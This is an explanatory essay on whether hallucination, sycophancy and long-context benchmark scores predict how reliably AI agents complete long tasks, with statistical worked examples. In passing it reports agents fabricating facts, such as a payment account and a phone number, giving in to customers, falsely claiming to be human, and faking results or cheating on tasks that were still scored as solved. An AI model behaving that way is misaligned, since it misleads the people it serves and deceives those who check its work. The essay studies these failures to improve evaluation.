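# Do hallucination, sycophancy and long-context benchmarks predict how reliably AI agents do long tasks?

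## The question and what has to be measured

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act on its own. The model reads the state of a task, chooses an action such as sending an email or running code, reads the result and chooses again. Developers have mostly tested language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks graded in a set way. Since early 2025, developers and outside researchers have also left agents in charge of whole projects for days or weeks. Some of the failures in those projects resemble three weaknesses that already have benchmarks: hallucination (stating invented facts), sycophancy (giving way to people even when the facts or instructions contradict them) and poor use of long context (failing to find or apply information from much earlier in the input). The question is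 whether scores on those benchmarks predict how reliably agents do long tasks.

In 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into discounts, and after announcing an end to them, it resumed them within days. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent publishing an iPhone app could not find login credentials that the researchers had already given it.

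The invented account looks like hallucination, the discounts like sycophancy and the missing credentials like loss of context, but these labels may not identify the cause. An agent that drops a policy it announced days earlier may be giving in to customers, or the announcement may no longer be in the text it can see. The app-publishing agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. This looks like hallucination, but Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. Some episodes fit none of the labels. For example, Anthropic could not explain why its shop agent spent part of two days claiming to be human.

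So the resemblance only suggests a shared cause. Comparing successive models is one way to test this. If an agent's invented account and a chatbot's invented fact have the same cause, models that improve on hallucination benchmarks should also invent fewer accounts.

### Models, harnesses and generations

The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. It handles text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Several weeks of a shop's messages and sales exceed that window, so Anthropic gave its shop agent tools for keeping notes. Many agents also rely on compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the history with a summary when the window fills. Any detail the summary omits is lost unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

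The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and runs the loop in which it acts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats every agent score as a joint score of model and harness. Computing resources can also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups. Question-answering benchmarks score the model's text directly, so their scores are less noisy than agent scores.

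A model generation is one step in a developer's sequence of releases, such as Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8. Ideally, a comparison between generations would change only the model, but the harness often changes too (Anthropic gave its shop agent new tools along with newer models), and the reasoning effort may also change. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how many tokens a model uses to think before it acts.

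### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues coined the term "open-world evaluation" for experiments like the shop and the app. They describe a gradient of methods that runs from single questions through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that check only the result, and agent benchmarks in which researchers also read the logs, to open-world evaluations. In an open-world evaluation, the agent typically works in a live setting on one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. Humans may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers usually judge it mainly by reading the record of what it did. No single feature determines whether an experiment qualifies. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include one in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, although it ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

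They justify this unwieldy approach by arguing that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Scores can rise without any real improvement because tasks precise enough to grade automatically can also be trained on, and because test questions leak into training data. Sandboxes also leave out many of the complications of real work. Conversely, an agent may fail a benchmark because it met a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, or because the testers could afford only a small budget for each of several hundred tasks.

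The app experiment illustrates both errors. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Humans stepped in five times, but four of those interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a software crash. An automated benchmark might well have counted those four against the agent. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a success despite the made-up phone number.

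Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. Researchers run each one only once or a few times, and two runs of the same agent can differ by more than two different agents do. These evaluations are also designed to find out what an agent *can* do under favourable conditions, whereas reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when someone repeats the same task or changes it slightly. Open-world evaluations provide the most lifelike evidence about long tasks, but they are poorly suited to comparing generations of models. Much of the evidence for that comparison therefore has to come from simulations and agent benchmarks that researchers can run many times.

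### Two claims and a third possibility

In a long-horizon task, an agent must take many dependent steps, over hours or simulated months, before anyone scores the result. There is no agreed threshold for how many steps make a task long-horizon. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves a single block reliably but fails completely when it must make three moves in a row, whereas a coding agent may take dozens of steps without trouble.

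According to the *reduction claim*, failures on such tasks consist of known component weaknesses and will shrink as those weaknesses shrink. An obvious objection is that the failures look far too large for that: how could a model that answers almost every question correctly ruin a business? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) supply the best reply in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single error sinks the task. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*, and the number of steps at which its success rate falls to *s* is approximately

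$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark, makes the feasible task ten times longer. On this view, small error rates are enough to explain a ruined business.

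If the reduction claim is right, agents running on a new model that hallucinates less but is otherwise unchanged should invent fewer accounts and phone numbers. Their results on long tasks should also improve, possibly by much more than the benchmark score did, but they should keep giving discounts until sycophancy falls too. Anthropic partly took this view in its first account of its shop. It speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests, and it expected improvements in general intelligence and long-context performance to help, along with better tools.

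The *separate-property claim* holds that long-horizon reliability depends on something the component benchmarks do not measure. A natural candidate is the ability to notice and undo mistakes, which tests of isolated questions hardly exercise. The claim challenges the formula's two assumptions, that errors are independent and that none are corrected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed, since runs tend to either go well or fail catastrophically.

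Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is ordinary long-context weakness and fits the reduction claim. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not, so it may matter less for current agents, most of which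 use such models.

Errors still cluster in realistic work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and scientific tasks. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Recovery depended heavily on whether the environment exposed the error, for example through a failing software test, and a question-answering benchmark has no such environment.

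These figures are good evidence against the simple formula but weaker evidence for a separate property. Some tasks are harder than others, so wrong steps will cluster in the hard ones even if no error causes the next. Rahman and colleagues also found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs. Both claims may well be partly true. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of very long exploration tasks, attributes failures both to agents locking on to their early assumptions as the run proceeds and to gaps in the model's abilities, such as weak reasoning or memory management.

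Under the strongest form of the separate-property claim, a better component score will not by itself change long-task reliability much. A new model could score better on the hallucination, sycophancy and long-context benchmarks and still do worse at a long task such as running a shop.

A third possibility makes the first two much harder to tell apart. New models tend to improve at nearly everything. Researchers summarise this pattern as a *general capability factor*, a single statistical dimension along which most benchmark scores rise and fall together across models. If hallucination scores and shop profits both improve from one generation to the next, the cause may be general improvement, and neither may have any particular effect on the other. Scores on chess puzzles might have predicted the profits equally well. For the reduction claim to hold, the component score must improve the prediction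 after general capability is taken into account, a property called *incremental validity*.

### What the tests measure

A component benchmark tests one weakness or skill in isolation, usually in one or a few turns. A typical hallucination question tests recall of a single checkable fact, such as the year a small railway station opened, and the grader marks the reply as right, wrong or declined. The error rate can be calculated over all questions or only over those the model attempted. A model that declines most questions will have a low error rate over all questions, even if it gets a large share of its attempts wrong.

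To measure sycophancy, a tester might ask for the capital of Australia and, after the model correctly answers Canberra, reply that it is surely Sydney. The score records whether the model changes its answer. This differs from a customer asking for a shop discount, where no fact is in dispute. A basic long-context item hides one sentence, such as the code to a storage locker, in several hundred pages of unrelated text and ends with a question about the code. Harder items require the model to combine scattered facts or keep track of a changing value, as in the running total above. In each case the question makes it clear that there is something to find, whereas an agent in the middle of a project has to work that out unprompted.

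The simplest measure of an agent's performance is task success, which depends on the final state of the world and not on the agent's report. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. This measure can still overstate how well an agent did. Rahman and colleagues found runs that counted as solved although the agent had deleted data or faked a result along the way.

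Pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all *k* attempts, is the relevant measure of reliability. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The same agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in pass^k. An agent that always solves half its tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%.

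Some simulations measure money earned. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Its score is the value of its cash and unsold stock at the end. This score has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after a pass-or-fail score would have reached 100%, but it depends on commercial skill as well as reliability.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, favours task length as a measure. Its 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. That is a low standard of reliability. If the simple formula held and steps took equal time, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about nine minutes.

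### What depends on the answer

Long trials are slow and expensive. A hallucination item needs one prompt and one reply, while a typical Vending-Bench run in 2025 used around 25 million tokens over five to ten hours. Vending-Bench results also varied so much between runs that a single run was never enough. The app experiment cost about $1,000, and the C compiler about $20,000.

If the reduction claim holds, a developer can run cheap tests on a new model before release and learn roughly which failures its agents will show. If the separate-property claim holds, an agent can be unreliable despite good component scores, and only long trials, repeated many times, will reveal the problem. Under the third possibility, cheap tests would still forecast agent performance, since almost any test would, but training a model specifically to hallucinate less might not help it run the shop.

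## How to compare gains across models, and how the comparison can mislead

To separate a specific link from general improvement, a researcher has to compare many models on both component benchmarks and long agent tasks. The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the models, including several generations from the same developer, and run them all with the same harness, reasoning effort and compaction rules, since a change in any of these can move an agent score by itself.
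2. Put the scores on a common scale, on which higher is always better and equal distances stand for roughly equal improvements.
3. Correlate the levels. Do models with high component scores also have high agent scores?
4. Correlate the changes. Do the generations that gained most on the component also gain most on the agent task?
5. Control for general capability. Among equally capable models, do those with better component scores also do better on the agent task?

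The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one score falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together). Steps 3, 4 and 5 can give very different values of *r* for the same models.

### Levels and changes

The table below gives invented scores for five successive models from one developer.

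| Model | Component score | Gain | Agent score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | 10 | – |
| B | 62 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| C | 68 | 6 | 28 | 10 |
| D | 78 | 10 | 37 | 9 |
| E | 85 | 7 | 50 | 13 |

The levels correlate at 0.99, but the gains correlate at −0.73. Model B, for example, made the largest gain on the component and the smallest on the agent task. The 0.99 overstates how well the component score predicts the agent score, because both rise with every release and any two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly.

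The correlation of −0.73 between the gains is also unreliable. It is calculated from only four gains, and its 95% interval, the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.99 to 0.78. It also depends on the scale. In percentage points, a rise from 50% to 55% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, although the second halves the remaining errors. A common alternative is the log-odds scale, which replaces a score *s* with ln(*s*/(100 − *s*)) and so stretches both ends of the range. On that scale the levels still correlate at 0.99, but the correlation between the gains weakens from −0.73 to about −0.2.

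Real scores also rise together over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On five widely used benchmarks, a linear time trend accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. Krakauer then subtracted the trend from each score, which left the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its release date. Among the 19 models with complete scores, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. The time trend therefore explains only part of the correlation, because models that score above the trend on one benchmark also tend to score above it on the others.

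### The expected relation is a curve

Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, but the reduction claim does not predict a straight line. Under the formula that Sinha and colleagues derived, small gains in accuracy per step bring large gains in the length of task that half of all runs complete. Suppose that a developer's successive models double this length each time:

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Steps at which half of runs succeed |
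|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.92% | 64 |
| 2 | 99.46% | 128 |
| 3 | 99.73% | 256 |
| 4 | 99.86% | 512 |

In this example, accuracy per step completely determines task length. But with each generation, the gain in accuracy roughly halves while the gain in steps doubles, so the two sets of gains correlate at −0.93. A researcher who correlated raw gains would reject the reduction claim even though it is exactly true here. Sinha and colleagues similarly point out that the steady doubling of METR's time horizons is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

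A fair comparison of gains across models needs measures that are related by a straight line. When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can feasibly complete, so plotting the logarithm of that length against the logarithm of the error rate gives a straight line. Many agent benchmarks instead report the success rate on tasks of fixed length, which does not rise in a straight line as accuracy improves. On a 100-step task, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% lifts the success rate only from almost zero to 0.6%, while raising it from 98% to 99% lifts the success rate from 13% to 37%. A study of weak models could therefore find that higher accuracy per step brings almost no benefit, and a study of stronger models could find a large one, even though accuracy affects success in the same way in both.

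The error rate on a component benchmark differs from the error rate per step, because test writers choose questions that models often get wrong. A model that invents answers to 40% of such questions might invent a fact in only one of several hundred steps of ordinary work. The straight line still holds if the two rates fall in proportion, but they may not. Several weaknesses can also contribute to the same error rate per step. If 1% of steps go wrong and hallucination causes a fifth of those errors, halving hallucination extends the feasible task only from 69 steps to about 77. A test of hallucination alone could therefore find very little even if the reduction claim is true, so the fairest test includes all the components together.

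Evidence is mixed on how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that ratio to be between a quarter and a sixth. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that a constant risk fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, strong models were nearly perfect up to some critical length, after which success dropped sharply.

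*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since dropped the constant-risk hypothesis in favour of a risk that falls as the task goes on. The paper argues that success rates across different tasks cannot show that risk falls within a task. If some tasks are riskier than others, agents fail early on the risky ones and the tasks that remain are mostly safe, so the average risk falls even if the risk within each task never changes. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. This is a reason to estimate the curve relating success to task length from the data when comparing model generations, and to check whether the conclusion holds with a different curve. METR's figures are somewhat reassuring because the trend hardly depended on the success threshold. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

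### Controlling for general capability

The partial correlation is the correlation between two scores after removing what a third score predicts about each of them. Write *C* for the component score, *A* for the agent score and *G* for general capability. Then

$$r_{CA\cdot G} = \frac{r_{CA} - r_{CG}\,r_{AG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CG}^2)(1 - r_{AG}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that the component and agent scores correlate with each other at 0.80, and with general capability at 0.90 and 0.85 respectively. If general capability were the only link between the two scores, they would correlate at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Only the remaining 0.035 needs another explanation, which corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.15. The component score therefore adds almost nothing to what general capability already predicts, despite its 0.80 correlation with the agent score. This result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs.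 If the agent score correlated with general capability at 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would double to 0.31.

The measure of general capability must not include the scores under study, as Krakauer's analysis shows. He summarised five benchmarks by their first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and subtracted it from each benchmark. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so each model's remainders had to sum to nearly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25 between benchmarks. The observed average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence that models trade one ability for another. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and short programs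 at 0.53. Including a long-context benchmark in the capability index would push its remainders towards negative correlations with the others in the same way.

Controlling for general capability can also remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to find, because better use of long context may be one reason newer models score higher on everything, including agent tasks. A partial correlation near zero means that the component benchmark adds little to a forecast, but the weakness it measures could still contribute to agents' failures.

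### Noise and small samples

Statisticians call the share of a score's variation that reflects real differences between models its reliability. This property of a measurement, here called *score reliability*, is distinct from how consistently an agent succeeds. Noise pulls correlations towards zero: the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two score reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.70 and the score reliabilities are 0.8 for the component and 0.5 for the agent task, the researcher should expect to see

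$$0.70 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44.$$

Agent task scores are likely to be less reliable than benchmark scores, because researchers can run each task only a few times. A weak correlation between a benchmark and a long simulation may therefore reflect noise in the simulation scores rather than the lack of a relationship.

Noise in the measure of general capability has the opposite effect and inflates the partial correlation. In the earlier case, general capability is the only link between the component and agent scores, which correlate at 0.765, and the true partial correlation is zero. If the capability measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the other two scores are free of noise, the formula gives a partial correlation of about 0.40. The component appears to have incremental validity only because the researcher measured capability badly, so an average over many benchmarks is a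 better control than any single one.

The change in score between model generations is noisier than a single score. If an agent succeeds on about half of 100 tasks, each run once, its score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 5 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 7 points. In the invented example, the agent gains ranged only from 8 to 13 points, so chance alone could have changed their order.

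Running each model more times reduces this noise but doesn't increase the number of models being compared. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about −0.19 to 0.86, which includes both no relation and a very strong one. Excluding zero from the interval would take 16 models for a correlation of 0.5, and more than 170 for a partial correlation of 0.15. These figures are optimistic because they assume that models are independent, while a developer's successive models share much of their data and training methods.

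*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small sample can produce a misleading correlation. Early in the audit, seven models had scores on both R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of agent behaviour are unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many comparisons between frontier models use seven models or fewer.

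### One factor or several

The third possibility, that new models improve at nearly everything, depends on most benchmark scores reflecting a single underlying dimension. Factor analysis tests this by estimating how few hidden variables can reproduce the correlations among a set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated strongly with that factor. These correlations, called loadings, ranged from 0.77 for the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond.

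The ten benchmarks included AA-LCR, a long-context benchmark with a loading of 0.875, and two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (0.834) and a version of τ-bench (0.818), in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation to expect from the general factor alone, which is 0.73 for AA-LCR and Terminal-Bench. A researcher who found that correlation between them would have found nothing beyond the general factor. Any specific contribution of long context has to come from the variance that the general factor doesn't explain, about 23% for AA-LCR and 30% for Terminal-Bench, and some of that is noise. None of the ten benchmarks tests hallucination or sycophancy directly.

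The same paper has an example of what incremental validity might look like. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Across six models, these scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. A predictor of a specific skill should show this pattern, but with only six models, the 95% interval for the 0.87 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The researchers also paired two of their other tests with benchmarks of similar skills. Those pairs correlated at only 0.43 and 0.24, and with ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

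The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer repeated his analysis for successive periods, using four benchmarks. The first principal component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. If the decline is real, component scores for newer models could predict more beyond what the factor predicts than the 75% figure suggests.

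It is clearer that the factor exists than what it represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines whether tests measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Kearns argues that factor models of benchmark scores often recover a language model's size, meaning its number of parameters, instead of an ability. His alternative treats size as an influence on several abilities, which produce the scores together with some measurement error. It had no dominant factor and fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model. It also predicted scores on unseen tests better than a model based only on size and performance trends. A control for general capability may therefore be partly a control for size. Comparing models of equal size would help, but developers rarely disclose the size of their frontier models.

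*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors rather than one, using 60 models and 44 tasks. One factor covered comprehension of long documents. Another included instruction-following and the version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in which models write out their answers. This gives some hope of separating long-context ability from hallucination. The result conflicts less with the single factor than it seems to, because a broader set of tasks can reveal more dimensions, and Maimon and colleagues used a more lenient rule for how many factors to keep. They also looked for uncorrelated, easily interpreted factors, which can spread one broad ability over several of them. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

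### Where the three weaknesses fit

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early study covering hallucination, sycophancy and long context, examined whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure capability. The researchers computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 general benchmarks and correlated it with scores on the safety benchmarks. TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 0.81, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages, at 0.89. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Resistance to sycophancy correlated with capability at −0.67, so more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

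Among the 2024 models, TruthfulQA and QuALITY scores correlated so strongly with general capability that a study of this size had little chance of detecting any predictive value beyond it. Sycophancy was easier to separate from capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, so general improvement could not explain a fall in sycophancy. But these models were from the Llama 3 70B generation, and later training may have changed or even reversed that relation.

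Ren and colleagues also show that two measures of nominally the same property can differ widely in how closely they correlate with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because it also improves when more answers are correct. Another measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, correlated at only 0.20. The same may apply to hallucination benchmarks. An error rate over all questions partly measures knowledge, so it may track general capability more closely than a measure of how a model responds to questions it cannot answer correctly.

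The 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that the general factor does not extend to every kind of test. Across 18 models, the median correlation between agent-safety scores was 0.22. The researchers then applied parallel analysis, a strict test that keeps a factor only if it explains more than a factor extracted from random data would, and found none that passed. Haznitrama and colleagues used the same test on their ten benchmarks and found one. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a hidden factor, and the safety tests were never meant to measure the same behaviour. Still, the contrast matters for sycophancy, which is more a tendency than a skill and may also vary between developers without following capability.

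Wang and colleagues also did something close to step 5. They measured general capability with two tests of static knowledge and found that it correlated at 0.60 with success on 40 τ²-bench retail tasks, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer over many turns. None of the three widely run safety benchmarks clearly improved the prediction after they controlled for capability; the largest partial correlation was 0.23 in size. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could have missed effects of useful size. Elsewhere in the audit, one partial correlation reached 0.72, between AgentHarm and a test of whether models give in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat their safety training. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so incremental validity may be easiest to find where the component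 and the outcome involve nearly the same behaviour.

None of these studies compares hallucination, sycophancy and long-context benchmarks with performance on long tasks across successive frontier models. Ren and colleagues covered all three weaknesses but not whether agents complete long tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues had long-context and agent scores but no direct test of hallucination or sycophancy, and Wang and colleagues studied other behaviours. The evidence therefore has to come from narrower comparisons, most of which cover far fewer models.

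### Scores that move for the wrong reason

So far, we have assumed that a higher score on a component benchmark means a smaller weakness. This can be false for several reasons, and each distorts the comparison differently.

The simplest problem is that benchmarks reach a ceiling. Once the best models score above about 90%, little room remains for differences between them, and many of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key. Krakauer estimated that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were levelling off at about 94%. If a hallucination benchmark reaches its ceiling while long tasks are still difficult, later generations of models will improve a lot on agent benchmarks and hardly at all on the hallucination benchmark. The gap arises because the hallucination benchmark can no longer measure improvement, but it could be mistaken for support for the separate-property claim.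 The log-odds scale helps only while the remaining errors are the models' own. Conversely, several generations may all score near zero on a new agent benchmark, even if each makes fewer errors per step than the last.

When scores reach a ceiling or the answer key is faulty, researchers usually release a harder or corrected version of the benchmark. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have wrong answers in the key. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90 on the old version and 100 on the corrected one, even though the model has not changed. Comparing newer models with older ones is safe only if someone reruns the older models on the new version. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every model on one fixed version of R-Judge.

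A scoring rule can mislead even when the questions are sound. The headline R-Judge score credits models for catching unsafe records but not directly for recognising harmless ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, beating five of the 21 models they tested. Similarly, a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a sycophancy benchmark in which users were always wrong, but it might do very badly with users who are right.

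Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, lets a model recall answers instead of working them out. Kearns cites experiments in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Contamination raises scores on public questions without improving performance on a long simulation, which weakens the observed link between the two. It can also create a false link between two public benchmarks if newer models have seen more of the questions in both.

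Gains from training aimed at a benchmark are harder to interpret. Developers know which tests their customers and rivals watch, and they can train on similar questions without copying any. If a model learns only to decline questions written in the style of a hallucination benchmark, its score rises but its behaviour on a long task, such as running a shop, stays the same. A developer might instead train a model to hallucinate less in general. That would provide the best evidence of whether hallucination affects long tasks, because hallucination would fall while general capability stayed roughly constant. Testing the model on a second hallucination benchmark, with a different format and private questions, can distinguish the two cases. If the score rises only on the well-known benchmark, the gain is little evidence that the model hallucinates less in general or will do better on long tasks.

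Comparisons can also mislead because developers choose which scores to publish. Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks was only 42% full, partly because older models predate the newer benchmarks. Kearns points to a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For the present question, the most damaging omission would be a score that fell. Suppose that model D in the invented example had done worse than C on the component benchmark, and its developer had left out the result. The data would then omit the one generation in which the component got worse while the agent improved, and the scores of the other four models would still correlate at about 0.99. Independent testers can prevent this by running every model on every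 benchmark, but that becomes much more expensive when a benchmark simulates a year of business.

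## Hallucination rates and task length in successive OpenAI models

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on one benchmark, but it could complete longer tasks. The benchmark, PersonQA, consists of questions about people that can be answered from public information. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions and o3 to 33%. METR ran o3 as an agent on software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon at about an hour and a half. It also found o3 more capable than the other public models at the time, including o1.

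This one case is compatible with the reduction claim, because improvements elsewhere may have outweighed the extra hallucination. But it suggests that PersonQA is a poor guide to performance on long tasks, partly because a model can hallucinate more on the benchmark while also answering more questions correctly. o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for o1. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but that the cause needed more research.

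The two percentages do not add up to 100, so both appear to be shares of all questions, with the remainder being questions the model declined. On that reading, o1 declined 37% of the questions and o3 only 8%. If *A* is the share of right answers and *H* the share of false ones, then the share of false answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly is

$$\frac{H}{1 - A}.$$

This comes to 30% for o1 and 80% for o3. o3 answered more of the questions about people correctly, but when it did not give the correct answer, it was much more likely than o1 to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

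The change was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where the hallucination rate rose from 44% to 51% and accuracy rose from 47% to 49%. PersonQA is also hard for outsiders to assess because it is an internal OpenAI test. Willison (2025) could find no further details about it and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

### The series from o1 to GPT-5.6

The table extends the comparison to later models. GPT-5 here means the "thinking" version, which OpenAI treats as the successor to o3. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and retested o3 and GPT-5, so each has two time horizons. A dash marks a missing figure.

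| Model | Hallucination result | Web access in that test | 50% time horizon | METR suite and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA 16%, SimpleQA 44% | not stated | shorter than o3's | – |
| o3 | PersonQA 33%, SimpleQA 51% | not stated | 94 min | old suite |
| o3, tested again | SimpleQA 46% | none | 121 min | new suite, before the March 2026 correction |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA 40% | none | 138 min; 214 min | old suite; new suite, before the correction |
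| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | – | 173 min | old suite |
| GPT-5.4 | baseline for GPT-5.5 | not stated | about 5.7 hours (weak source) | new suite, corrected; cheating counts as failure |
| GPT-5.5 | 3% fewer replies with an error than GPT-5.4, on chats that users had flagged | not stated | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 11.3 hours; over 270 hours | new suite, corrected; cheating counts as failure; cheating counts as success |

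METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is the source for the horizons up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The GPT-5.4 figure deserves little weight because it comes from an AI-generated news item by Smith that repeats a claim from an unnamed observer. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) is the source for GPT-5.6 Sol.

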